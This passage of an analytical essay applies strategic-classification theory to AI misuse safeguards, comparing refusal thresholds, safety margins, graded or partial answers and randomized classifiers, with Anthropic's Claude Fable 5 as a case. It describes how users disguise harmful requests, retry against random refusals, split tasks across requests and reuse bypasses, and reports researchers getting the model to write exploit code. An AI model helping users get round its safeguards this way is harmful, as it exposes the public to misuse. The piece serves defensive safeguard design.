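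Free disguise causes a different problem, which a longer scale wouldn't fix. In another of their examples, harmful requests score 1, harmless ones score 2 or 3, and moving from 1 to 2 costs nothing. A harmful user can then do anything that a harmless user at 2 can do, at the same cost, so no yes-or-no gate can tell them apart. With a third of requests at each score, the best possible accuracy is two thirds. (A gate with intermediate responses can do better in both examples.)

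The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" comes close to this case, because the intruder can use the programmer's wording without any disguise.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's safety margin is a practical version of the move from 50 to 52. A request must look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic says it can adjust the size of the margin. In cybersecurity, the margin largely overlaps with what the company calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research, or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them.

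The margin also limits what a user gains from a successful bypass. Anthropic explains that many bypasses unblock only one specific behavior. If a disguise moves a request only slightly past the boundary, the user gets something from the margin, which was probably harmless anyway, while the most dangerous requests remain blocked. The threshold of 52 has the same effect in the example, where two points of disguise are enough for a user at 50 but not for one at 49.

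Outside testers soon encountered the enlarged margin that Anthropic set for the launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* charts how often Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on various benchmarks, including 100 percent of the time on ProgramBench.

This margin did not stop every bypass. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. These results suggest that the bypass unlocked only capabilities within the margin.

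Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier against the reported behavior before restoring access on July 1. It blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The model predicts this trade-off, although here the threshold effectively became stricter for only one kind of request. Anthropic does not say how many more harmless requests it now blocks, and the 99 percent figure covers only the known technique.

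### A better estimator or a looser threshold?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then on August 7 announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, calls this a loosening but notes that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stays off limits. "Loosens" is a fair description for people with everyday health questions. But an operator can reduce fallbacks in two ways, and only one of them necessarily makes misuse easier.

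Suppose a question about a blood test and a disguised question about a toxin both score 60 for how safe they look, and the threshold is 80. Lowering the threshold to 55 lets both through. If the operator instead retrains the estimator to recognize ordinary medical questions, the blood test question might score 90 while the toxin question stays at 60. Only the blood test question would then pass the original threshold.

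Anthropic's account mostly fits the second description. The company rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Of these steps, lowering a threshold would have required only the check. Anthropic's diagram does show the boundary moving toward the harmful side, but the company attributes the move to the classifier getting better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones.

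However, a better estimator isn't necessarily harder to game. Each new exemption gives harmful users something to imitate, and a smaller margin means they need less disguise to pass the gate. The update is safe against adaptive users only if they lose a lot by imitating an exempt question. They may well, because a question that passes for everyday health advice will tend to get an answer at that level, which is of little use to someone who needs laboratory detail. But checking existing content can't establish this.

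An operator can also raise the cost of disguise, which reduces the margin it needs. If each point costs 1/2 instead of 1/3 in the 1-to-100 example, a threshold of 51 is enough to stop every harmful user, and the only harmless users who have to raise their scores are those at 50. Anthropic's charge for some blocked biology requests tends to raise the cost of disguise.

The margin is still wide in Anthropic's current models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, the version anyone can use. On its help page, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

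### How much depends on the assumptions?

The threshold of 52 makes no mistakes only if harmless users game the gate too. Those at 50 and 51 have to know that they fall short, know how to gain the missing points, and think it worth the effort. Dalvi and colleagues assume that only the adversary changes anything. On that assumption, the threshold of 52 refuses the harmless requests at 50 and 51, while the threshold of 50 admits the harmful ones raised from 48 and 49. With one request at each score, both gates make two mistakes. Their assumption is probably closer to how a safety margin works in practice, since most honest users don't study the classifier. The stricter threshold is then worthwhile only if helping a harmful user is worse than refusing a harmless one, which is Anthropic's stated reason for blocking so much biology.

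It is cautious to assume that harmful users have full information about the classifier. AI companies don't publish their classifiers, so a harmful user has to learn the boundary by trial and error and may misjudge it. Brückner and Scheffer still prefer to assume that a spammer knows the filter, because he can probe it.

The operator also has to know how much disguise costs users. If it sets the threshold at 52 assuming that each point of disguise costs 1/3, but the true cost is 1/6, harmful users with scores of 47, 48 and 49 all get in. If the true cost is 1/2, the gate needlessly refuses harmless users with scores of 50. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that neither side is likely to know the other's costs exactly, but they think a rough guess is usually possible.

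Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. They deliberately gave it wrong estimates of how hard gaming was for spammers, then calculated how spammers would respond given the true difficulty. The algorithm still beat a standard classifier that ignored gaming, even when spammers gamed only a little. Combining the algorithm with the standard classifier often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. These results are encouraging, but the spammers were simulated, and the true difficulty was a distorted version of the estimates rather than something unforeseen.

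For AI safeguards, even the rough amount of effort needed to lower a risk score is uncertain. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic judged breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which is hard to convert into effort per point. The first person to find a bypass may spend months on it, but anyone who reads a published description can reuse it with almost no effort. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses accounts for this by giving a higher severity to techniques that are easy to obtain and to turn into a working attack. A margin wide enough for the discoverer may be too narrow for everyone who comes later, until the operator retrains the classifier.

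Users in the example also value full help equally, but a programmer and a well-funded intruder probably would not. If help is worth 3 to harmful users and 1 to harmless ones, the operator needs a threshold of 58 to keep every harmful user out. Harmless users from 50 to 55 would then need effort worth 1 or more to get in, so they give up, and no threshold separates the two groups perfectly any longer. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to users who value the outcomes differently.

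The same paper criticizes the assumption that a single scale can capture how hard it is to disguise one request as another. If each request has one position on a scale of difficulty, then for any two requests, changing the higher one into the lower one takes no effort, which the paper calls unrealistic. A user who turned a question about network security into one about cell cultures, or the reverse, would lose most of what he wanted to know.

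Hardt and colleagues partly address this by allowing several routes of disguise, each with its own scale of difficulty. Users take the easiest route, so the operator needs a threshold on every scale, and a request has to clear them all. Finding good thresholds takes much more work as routes are added. With 1,000 labeled examples, one route gives about a thousand possibilities to check, and three routes give about a billion. The researchers also prove that when the difficulty of disguise can follow any pattern, no efficient method can always come very close to the best gate, even if the operator knows the truth about every request (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP). *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates this result and also considers the more modest goal of a locally optimal gate. The proof concerns worst cases, so a particular safeguard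 may be easier to tune, but an operator can't assume that the threshold it has found is the best one.

Finally, real users don't calculate best responses. Dalvi and colleagues call the assumption of optimal play "highly unrealistic", and Brückner and Scheffer's solution is optimal for the filter only if the spammer acts rationally. Many harmful users will give up after one refusal even when a small change would have worked, which makes a threshold of 52 stricter than necessary. Others will put more effort into getting an answer than it is worth. The Amazon researchers, for instance, were testing the safeguard and didn't need the vulnerabilities. A margin based on the answer's value to an attacker won't deter someone whose goal is to beat the gate.

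## Can a graded response remove the reason to disguise a request?

In theory, a graded response can remove the reason to disguise a request. Users disguise requests because a small change in the score can turn a refusal into full help. If the response improves slowly enough as a request looks safer, the extra help is never worth more than the effort of disguising the request, so users do best to send what they first wrote. Braverman and Garg proved that the best gate of this kind is at least as efficient as any other when the effort of harmless users counts as a loss. However, their gate varies the chance of full help, while current AI systems vary how much help an answer contains. The proof covers partial answers only under extra assumptions.

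### A gate that nobody gains by gaming

So far f(y), the gate's decision, has been either 1 for full help or 0 for refusal. Braverman and Garg let it take any value in between, which stands for the chance that the request gets full help. Users know these chances but not how the draw will turn out. Someone who sends y in place of x raises his chance by f(y) − f(x) and pays the disguise cost c(x, y). Nobody gains by gaming if, for every pair of requests,

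f(y) − f(x) ≤ c(x, y)

A limit like this on how fast a function can rise is called a **Lipschitz condition**. In the model, users leave a request alone when disguising it would make them no better or worse off. An operator who doesn't want to rely on that assumption can make the chance rise slightly more slowly.

In the 1-to-100 example, full help is worth 1 to the user and each point of disguise reduces his payoff by 1/3, so the chance of full help may rise by at most 1/3 per point. One gate that meets this limit gives no help up to 48, a 1/3 chance of full help at 49, a 2/3 chance at 50 and certain help from 51. A harmful user at 49 who disguised his request as a 51 would raise his chance of help by 2/3 but lose 2/3 to the disguise, so he gains nothing overall. A user at 48 would likewise lose 1 to get help worth 1.

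This gate still gives the harmful user at 49 full help one time in three and refuses the harmless user at 50 one time in three. With one user at each score, that averages two thirds of a mistake per 100 requests, for an accuracy of 0.9933. Efficiency, which is accuracy minus the effort of harmless users, is also 0.9933, because nobody makes any effort. The graded gate is therefore more efficient but less accurate than the threshold of 52, which has an efficiency of 0.99 and an accuracy of 1.

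A graded response can also be more accurate than a yes-or-no gate when the scale is too short for a stricter threshold. In Braverman and Garg's two-score example, harmful requests score 1, harmless ones score 2, and disguising a request takes effort equal to half the value of getting help. Every yes-or-no gate then gets half its decisions wrong. Suppose the operator instead always helps at score 2 and helps half the time at score 1. Disguise would raise a harmful user's chance of help from 50 to 100 percent, a gain that only equals the effort, so he has no reason to disguise his request. All the harmless users get help and half the harmful ones don't, which raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75.

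### Why the most efficient gate needs no disguise

Braverman and Garg show in Theorem 1 that for any gate, there is another that is at least as efficient and that nobody games. They assume that disguising a request is never a benefit in itself, that making a request look riskier takes no effort, and that going through an intermediate version never takes less effort than changing the request directly.

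The proof starts with any gate f and builds a new gate g. The idea is to give each user immediately what he would have had left after paying for his best disguise:

g(x) = the largest value of f(y) − c(x, y) over all versions y

This is always a valid probability. It can't fall below f(x), because users can send the original at no cost, and it can't exceed 1, because disguise never has a negative cost.

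Next, the proof shows that nobody games g. Suppose a user at x considers disguising his request as x′. Under the old gate, users at x′ had some best version to send, y′. The user at x could also have sent y′, at a cost at most c(x, x′) higher than theirs, so his value under the old gate was at most c(x, x′) below theirs. Since g sets the chance at each point equal to the old gate's value there, moving from x to x′ raises his chance by at most c(x, x′), which is the Lipschitz condition.

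The last step is to compare efficiency. Suppose a harmless user used to put 2/3 of a unit of effort into disguise to be sure of help. Under g she uses no disguise and has a 1/3 chance of help. Her chance of a correct decision falls by 2/3, but she saves 2/3 in effort, so her contribution to efficiency stays the same. A harmful user who used to put in the same effort also drops to a 1/3 chance of help. Because the operator wanted to refuse him, accuracy improves by 2/3, and efficiency rises by the same amount because it never counted his effort. Converting a yes-or-no gate to g therefore raises efficiency by exactly the amount of effort that harmful users had been putting into disguise.

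Applying the conversion to the four thresholds from the 1-to-100 example gives these results:

| Original threshold | Accuracy | Efficiency | Accuracy and efficiency after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 51 | 0.99 | 0.9867 | 0.9933 |
| 52 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Harmful users put no effort into disguise at the threshold of 52, because it already keeps them out. Converting it to a graded gate therefore leaves its efficiency at 0.99 and only lowers its accuracy. The best graded gate comes from the threshold of 51, where the harmful user at 49 had been putting in an effort of 2/3 to get in. So the operator has to choose where on the scale the gradual rise should sit, rather than just soften its existing threshold.

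### When does grading beat a strict threshold?

The answer depends partly on how much weight the operator gives to honest users' effort. Braverman and Garg note that their theorem fails if a unit of that effort counts for less than a unit of accuracy. In the example, the graded gate is more efficient than the threshold of 52 if effort counts for more than two thirds as much as a mistake. An operator that gives effort no weight would choose the threshold.

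That comparison is generous to the threshold, though, because it assumes that honest users game the gate too. If the honest users at 50 and 51 send their requests unchanged, the threshold's accuracy falls to 0.98. The graded gate's accuracy stays at 0.9933 because its results don't depend on who knows how to game it.

Grading has a larger advantage when harmful users want the help more. If full help is worth 3 to them and 1 to everyone else, even the best threshold makes six mistakes per 100 requests, by admitting harmful users, refusing harmless ones or some of each. A graded gate can remove the incentive to disguise a request by raising the chance of help by only 1/9 per point, since 1/9 of something worth 3 is 1/3, which equals the burden of shifting the score by one point. The chance of help then rises across eight intermediate scores instead of two, and the gate averages 2.2 mistakes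 per 100 requests. Its accuracy and efficiency are both 0.978, higher than the threshold's.

The trade-off is starker when disguise takes little effort. At an effort of 1/51 per point, the effort honest users must make under the threshold of 100 cuts its efficiency to 0.75. The best graded gate spreads the rise over scores from 25 to 75 and reaches 0.87 on both measures. It spares honest users all that effort but gives some chance of full help to 25 harmful users whom the threshold would have stopped. Few operators would accept that exchange for a request about a pathogen.

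Braverman and Garg also prove that making disguise harder never reduces the best achievable efficiency. A gate gradual enough to stop gaming when disguise is easy also stops it when disguise is hard, so the operator can keep the old gate or switch to a steeper one that makes fewer mistakes.

The operator has to avoid overestimating the effort that disguise takes, however. Suppose it builds the gate for an effort of 1/3 per point, but the true effort is 1/6. Each point of disguise is now worth twice the effort, so users disguise their requests until they reach 51, where help is certain. The harmful users from 46 to 49 all get help, and accuracy falls to 0.96. The threshold of 52 would have admitted only three of them. A graded gate that is too steep behaves like a threshold placed where full help begins, which is lower than a careful operator would have set it. The opposite error does less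 harm, because if the operator assumes 1/6 and the true effort is 1/3, nobody games the gate and its accuracy is 0.985. When the effort is uncertain, it is safer to make the response rise too slowly than too fast.

### When honest users do the extra work

An operator that cares only about accuracy may prefer a gate that harmless users have to game. Braverman and Garg show this with their three-score example. Harmful users can move from 1 to 2 with no effort, and reaching 3 from either score takes an effort of 0.9. No yes-or-no gate gets more than two thirds of its decisions right. Their gate always helps at 3, never helps at 2, and helps with 10 percent probability at 1.

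A harmful user at 1 has no reason to move, because reaching 3 would take 0.9 in effort and raise his chance by 0.9. Harmless users at 2 have no chance where they are, so they spend 0.9 in effort to reach 3. They could drop to 1 with no effort, but Braverman and Garg assume that people go for the highest chance that is worth the effort. Accuracy rises to 0.97. Efficiency stays at two thirds, the same as if the operator had helped everyone, because the harmless users' effort cancels the improvement.

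Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, reach a similar design for tests such as vehicle emissions checks, where manufacturers have rigged cars to look cleaner than they are. An approver wants to accept only applicants who meet a standard, but every applicant wants approval and can falsify results at a cost. The best test sets a pass mark above the true standard. Applicants who reach it get the highest chance of approval. Those below it get that chance minus what it would cost them to falsify a result at the pass mark, or no chance if the cost exceeds it.

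Every applicant below the pass mark who has some chance of approval is then indifferent between falsifying and not falsifying. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that these applicants choose whichever is better for the approver, so qualified applicants falsify up to the pass mark and unqualified ones don't. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because it separates the two groups.

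How much chance the unqualified get depends on how costly falsification is. In one illustration, true scores are spread evenly from −3 to 2, and applicants at 0 or above are qualified. Raising a score by d points costs γ × d/(1 + d), where γ sets the overall level of cost and approval is worth 1. The formula gives the following tests:

| Cost level γ | Pass mark | Chance of approval if qualified | Chance if just below the standard |
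|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% |

At the highest falsification cost, a stricter pass mark is enough, as the threshold of 52 was. At a cost of 1.3, the pass mark is already at the top of the scale, but an applicant just below the standard could still reach it for 0.87, which is less than the 1 that approval is worth to him. Giving him a 13 percent chance of approval without falsifying covers the difference, so he has no reason to falsify. At a cost of 1, very poor applicants would also gain by falsifying, so the approver has to reduce that gain by turning down one qualified applicant in five.

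If people can falsify what a test measures without effort or penalty, even the best test conveys no information. Any graded response has the same limit, because if the intruder and the programmer send exactly the same words, they get the same chance of help, no matter how finely the operator grades it.

Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the best test has to induce falsification, while Braverman and Garg's most efficient gate has none. The results differ because the approver in the first model doesn't count applicants' losses from falsifying. In the paper's illustration, applicants can lose more than half of what they would have had if the approver knew the truth. As an AI safeguard, this kind of test would also require honest programmers to realize that they should reword their requests. Those who didn't would often be refused, so the design looks much less practical than one that lets everybody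 write plainly. In a preliminary follow-up, *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), Perez-Richet and Skreta again find that the best approval rules in several standard cases make some applicants take on the burden of falsifying.

In Li and Qiu's *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026), a planner distributes a limited supply, such as public housing, and cares about both reaching the most deserving applicants and applicants' welfare. When the supply grows with the number of applicants, the best rule draws lots among people near the cutoff. This removes their reason to exaggerate, and people slightly above them no longer have to exaggerate to stay ahead. The loss in matching is small because the people in the lottery are almost equally deserving. Compromises that leave people making a small effort to exaggerate are never optimal. An AI operator can help any number of users,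 so the part of the result that comes from competition doesn't apply, but the advice to soften the decision near the cutoff agrees with Braverman and Garg's.

### Mixing two classifiers

Braverman and Garg's results apply to a single scale, but real requests differ in many ways at once. A system can grade the chance of help without a single scale by choosing at random between classifiers. The graded gate in the 1-to-100 example already works like this, because it gives the same chances as drawing a threshold of 49, 50 or 51 with equal probability.

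*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies this approach for any kind of classifier. The operator announces a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then draws one at random for each decision. Users know the probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn. The best mixture does at least as well as the best single classifier, because always using one classifier is a mixture that gives it probability 1. The operator has to keep to the announced probabilities, even when a single classifier would do better on the resulting data.

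To see when a mixture does strictly better, take an even mix of classifiers A and B, and measure every error rate after users have adapted. The saving from mixing is

saving = error of A + error of B − 2 × error of the mixture

A and B may each fall somewhat short of the best single classifier. Geary and Gouk prove that the mixture beats that classifier exactly when the saving is larger than the sum of the two shortfalls. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the more useful part of their work is identifying three mechanisms that can produce a saving. The mechanisms are easiest to see with an intruder for whom full help is worth 1.

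- **Dilution:** Both classifiers would refuse his original request. Getting past A costs him 0.3, getting past B costs 0.4, and getting past both costs 0.9. Against either one alone he would pay and be sure of help. Against the mixture, he does best to target A only, and he gets in half the time.
- **Deterrence:** Getting past either classifier costs between 0.5 and 1, and getting past both costs more than 1. He would pay 0.6 for certain help but not for a 50 percent chance, so he sends the original and gets a refusal.
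- **Settling:** A already accepts his original request and B doesn't. He would have paid 0.6 to get past B if it were the only classifier. Now he has a 50 percent chance for nothing, and the other 50 percent isn't worth 0.6, so he settles for what he has.

All three affect harmless users in the same position just as strongly. A programmer whom both classifiers wrongly flag may also give up, or get help only half the time. Mixing therefore helps only if more harmful than harmless users are in these positions. Users whom both classifiers accept from the start lose nothing. Geary and Gouk conclude that the operator should look for classifiers that are each accurate on unaltered data but that users have to game in different ways.

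The researchers tested equal mixtures of two decision trees, which are classifiers built from yes-or-no questions, on three datasets about card fraud, consumer credit and house prices. The users were simulated and always chose their best response. For each dataset, the researchers scored 2,000 random pairs from a pool of nearly optimal trees and compared the best pair with the best single tree. At the disguise cost where the gap was widest, the mixture raised accuracy by 0.13 on card fraud, 0.08 on credit and 0.15 on houses. The card fraud gain of 0.13 is half the difference between the saving, 0.33, and the two trees' combined shortfalls, 0.07.

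The advantage appeared only when disguise was moderately hard. When it was very hard nobody used it, and when it was very easy everybody did, so the mixture and the single tree performed about the same. At one difficulty level on the credit data, the mixture did worse. Using more than two trees helped little further. These gains are the largest across a range of difficulty levels, on one split of the data, so an operator who can't choose how hard disguise is should expect smaller ones. The datasets also have between 8 and 29 numerical features, and users in the model can calculate exactly how to change them, which has no equivalent for requests written in ordinary language.

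Learning a good mixture from live traffic may be harder still. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) distinguishes users who respond to the announced odds, as in Braverman and Garg's model, from users who see which classifier the operator has drawn before they respond. It cites earlier work showing that when users see only the odds, an operator who learns as it goes may keep making more mistakes than the best fixed classifier, at a rate that doesn't fall over time. If users see the draw, that rate can shrink toward zero. Hiding the draw deters gaming, but the proofs of its benefit assume the operator already knows its users and how hard gaming is for them.

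### A chance of full help or certain partial help?

These theorems all concern the probability of receiving a complete answer. The programmer with a 2/3 chance receives either a complete answer or none, whereas safe completion and fallback give her a reduced answer every time. In the model, a chance of a complete answer is equivalent to a guaranteed reduced answer only if value and harm are both proportional to the amount of help, so that a third of an answer is worth a third as much to the user and does a third of the damage.

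For a random gate, proportional value is a mild assumption. Someone who cares about the average outcome values a 1/3 chance of an answer at a third of the answer. Geary and Gouk note that people who dislike risk would value it at less, which would deter gaming more strongly. Partial answers have no such rule. If v(a) is what a share a of the full help is worth to a user, the condition for nobody to gain by gaming becomes

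v(help for y) − v(help for x) ≤ c(x, y)

Suppose the gate in the 1-to-100 example gives a third of the help at 49, two thirds at 50 and all of it from 51. One intruder may get most of what he needs from the first third, such as the general location of a flaw. If that third is worth 0.6 to him, he will give up 1/3 to move from 48 to 49. Another intruder may need a complete, working result. If two thirds of the help is worth only 0.2 to him, he will give up 1/3 to move from 50 to 51 and gain 0.8. Each step adds the same amount of help but not the same value, so both intruders have a reason to disguise their requests.

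An operator could instead space the steps by their value to users, giving less at 49 to stop the first intruder and more at 50 to stop the second. But the same gate handles both intruders, as well as programmers who may value partial answers differently from either. To deter everyone, no step can be worth more than the trouble of disguising a request to gain it, even to the user who values that step most. This may require many small steps, and the imprecision of FlexGuard's severity scores suggests that current estimators can't support very many.

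Fallback to a weaker model resembles a random gate. If the weaker model can complete a third of the tasks that the stronger one can, a user who doesn't know whether his task is in that third has roughly a 1/3 chance of full help. The outcome depends on the task's difficulty instead of a random draw. This favors the operator, because the tasks that the weaker model fails are more likely to be the ones that the operator most wants to block.

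A true lottery has a serious weakness in a chat service because users can resend the same request. With a 1/3 chance each time, five independent attempts have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. If users can retry without limit or penalty, any chance above zero soon practically guarantees help, and the graded gate becomes a threshold at 49. The operator could keep the same draw for each user and request, but it would have to recognize reworded requests and second accounts. Repeating a request doesn't help if the partial answer always omits the same details, but the operator still has to watch for users who combine several partial answers into a full one.

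Random gates can be fairer than fixed ones in one way and less fair in another. Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that a fixed threshold always treats some nearly identical people very differently. At the threshold of 52, the user at 50 can get full help by making an effort, while the user at 49 gets nothing. Spreading a random threshold over a wide enough range limits such gaps. But two people who send identical requests may then get opposite answers, and Braverman and Garg point out that the law sometimes forbids this. Giving partial help with certainty avoids both problems, since similar requests get similar answers and identical ones get the same treatment.

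For the most serious harms, a lottery is hard to defend, because a 1/3 chance of full help toward a biological weapon is far too high. A partial answer lets the operator choose which third of the help to give, but this is an advantage only if the operator can find a third that is mostly harmless. In the 1-to-100 example, suppose that giving the harmful user at 49 a third of the help does 90 percent of the damage that full help would. Even if nobody games the gate, its efficiency then falls from 0.9933 to 0.988, slightly below that of the plain threshold at 52.

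## When is a firm refusal better than partial help?

A firm refusal is better than partial help when part of an answer enables most of the harm, or when a harmful user can combine partial answers into a complete one. It also requires less knowledge of users, because setting a refusal threshold depends on how much a harmful user values full help, while scaling help to the risk score also depends on how much they value each part. When none of these problems applies, partial help can leave honest users much better off, especially if harmful users want the help much more than honest users do.

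### When harmful users want the help more

This invented example uses Braverman and Garg's 1-to-100 scale. Requests at 50 or above are harmless, and each point of disguise still subtracts 1/3 from a user's payoff. But full help is now worth 10 to harmful users and 1 to harmless ones.

A harmful user with a score of 49 is willing to raise it by up to 29 points through disguise, so the threshold must be 79 to keep every harmful user out. Harmless users are willing to raise their scores by two points at most, so those at 77 and 78 get in with some effort. If there is one user at each score, the gate refuses the 27 from 50 to 76. Harmless users then lose the equivalent of 28 full answers, 27 from refusals and one from the combined effort of the two who get in.

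A graded gate can keep harmful users out with about half that loss. It gives no help at scores up to 49, then adds a thirtieth of full help for each further point, reaching full help at 79. Each added thirtieth is worth 1/3 to a harmful user, but he loses the same amount by disguising himself enough to gain that point, so gaming the score gains him nothing. The honest user at 50 gets very little help, the one at 64 gets half an answer, and the one at 78 gets nearly a full answer. In total, honest users lose the equivalent of 14.5 full answers.

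### What is part of an answer worth?

That result assumes that half an answer is worth half as much as a whole one. If the value to a harmful user is instead proportional to the square root of the share he gets, a quarter of an answer is worth half the whole, or 5. The straight ramp then rises too fast at the bottom, where each bit of added help is worth the most to him. To remove his reason to disguise the request, the operator has to square the ramp, so that at a score of 64, halfway up, the gate gives only a quarter of an answer instead of half. The loss to honest users then rises from 14.5 to about 19.5.

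For each of several value curves, the table shows the most generous gate that gives harmful users no help and no reason to game the risk score. In every case, honest users value help in proportion to how much they get.

| What part of an answer is worth to a harmful user | Help at a score of 64 | Full answers that honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Half an answer is worth a quarter of the whole (square) | 71% | 9.5 |
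| Half is worth half (straight line) | 50% | 14.5 |
| A quarter is worth half (square root) | 25% | 19.5 |
| A sixteenth is worth half (fourth root) | 6% | 23.5 |
| Any scrap is worth the whole | 0% | 28 |

In the last row, any help the gate gives below 79 would give harmful users what they want. The safe ramp is therefore the same as the binary threshold, so grading the help has no benefit.

An operator is unlikely to know which row applies to it. If it builds the straight ramp but the true curve is the square-root one, a harmful user with a score of 49 gains most by raising it to 57. The disguise lowers his payoff by about 2.7, but he gets 27 percent of full help, which raises it by about 5.2. Every harmful user down to a score of 42 gains from the same move, so eight of them each get about a quarter of an answer.

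The threshold of 79 doesn't have this weakness, because full help is worth 10 on all of these curves. But it does depend on that number. If full help is really worth 12, the harmful users from 44 to 49 get past the threshold and receive full answers, though they also reach the top of the straight ramp. So a mistake about the value of full help hurts both gates, while a mistake about the value of partial help hurts only the graded one.

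### How much damage does part of an answer do?

The harm from a partial answer may not shrink in proportion to its value. In Braverman and Garg's two-score example, a gate that always helped at score 2 and gave half the help at score 1 raised accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75. The partial help at score 1 went to harmful users. If half an answer does as much harm as a full one, accuracy falls back to 0.5, the same as helping everyone in full.

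The operator could try to recover the gain by giving nothing at score 1 and half an answer at score 2. This restores the 0.75, but only if harmful users value half an answer half as much as a full one. If half an answer is as useful to them as a full one, they will go to the trouble of disguising their requests to get it, while honest users still receive only half. Accuracy then drops to 0.25, which is worse than refusing everyone.

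In the mixed-stakes example, the ramp gives harmful users no help because they all score 49 or below. But real estimators make mistakes, and an intruder who asks the programmer's question in the programmer's words might score 64 without trying. The ramp would give him half an answer, while the threshold would refuse him at first. If he is willing to disguise the request, he can gain the 15 points he needs at a cost of 5 and get full help, so the ramp is safer. If he gives up after the first refusal, the threshold is safer because he gets nothing.

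Suppose that he is the second kind, and that honest users don't game the gate either. The threshold then refuses all 29 honest users with scores from 50 to 78, while the ramp gives them the equivalent of 14.5 full answers. If half an answer does half the damage, refusal is better only when a full answer does more harm than losing 29 honest answers. If half an answer does 90 percent of the damage, that number falls to about 16. For a routine software flaw, the damage could be above or below those figures. For a pathogen, it is so far above them that the exact shape of the curve hardly matters, and a single misjudged request can do more harm than partial help will ever do good.

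Partial help is safest when the harm requires several steps and the answer leaves out one that the user can't supply. Anthropic's draft scale for bypasses rates a technique partly by how many different tasks it works on, because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step. The scale also rates a technique lower if its output is often wrong, since the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works. An expert can do that, so the same partial answer may be useless to a novice and nearly complete for a well-resourced intruder, who is also most able to disguise a request.

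### Repeated tries and combined answers

Retries defeat a lottery even when the odds are low. At 10 percent per attempt, 20 independent attempts have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. For a chance p on each of K attempts, the formula is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for repeated independent attempts to show how misleading a single test can be. A failure rate of 1 percent per attempt becomes about a 60 percent chance of at least one failure over 90 attempts. The paper cautions that the formula may not fit attackers who learn from each failure, or requests that differ in difficulty. It recommends that developers report cumulative failure under repeated interaction. Under the same formula, an operator who wants to keep the total chance of failure at 10 percent over 20 attempts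 would have to hold the rate per attempt to about 0.5 percent.

Some refusals have this problem too. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time it receives it. Here, a refusal counts as firm only if the system gives it every time.

The danger of partial answers is that a user can ask for the parts separately. On the straight ramp, a harmful user at 49 who raises a request to 52 puts 1 unit of effort into the disguise and gets a tenth of an answer. If he needs a new disguise for each of ten requests, and each returns a different tenth, the whole answer takes 10 units of effort, exactly what it is worth to him, so he gains nothing and the ramp still works. If he can reuse the disguise, he gets the same ten parts for 1 unit of effort.

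A reusable disguise also weakens the binary threshold, but more slowly. Reaching a score of 79 takes 10 units of effort the first time, so a harmful user still gains nothing from a single answer and gains only if they have a second task to finish.

Users can also split a task into requests that they don't need to disguise. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) discusses people who used AI systems to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for ordinary help with cover letters and interview questions. The paper argues that no system can detect this kind of misuse by judging individual prompts, and that the provider has to examine activity across separate conversations and users. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, since honest users send the same requests every day.

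### When a soft answer prolongs the exchange

A partial answer can also help a harmful user by showing them what to ask next. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a conversation as a game in which the AI system accepts each prompt, rejects it, or redirects the user toward something safer. The attacker sees the reply and chooses the next prompt. If the conversation ends in a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Both get 0 if it ends in a safe exchange or a block.

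Han and Zhu solve the game backward from the last round, so the value of each reply depends on the best follow-up it leaves open. If the defender accepts a disguised harmful prompt, it gets −1 at once. Rejecting the prompt ends that line of play at 0. Redirecting also avoids immediate harm, but the attacker can build a follow-up on the safer reply, and if the system accepts that follow-up, the defender still gets −1. For such a prompt, redirecting can therefore do as well as rejecting but never better.

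The payoffs largely guarantee that result, because the defender loses nothing by refusing an honest user. Adding such a loss can reverse the result. Suppose one in ten people who send a certain prompt is harmful, a redirection gives each honest user half the value of a full answer, and one in five harmful users turns the redirection into a jailbreak. For every 100 prompts, redirecting gives honest users the equivalent of 45 full answers and leads to two jailbreaks. Rejection is better only if a jailbreak is more than 22.5 times as bad as denying an honest user one full answer. In an ordinary chat service, a rejected attacker can also open a new conversation and try again.

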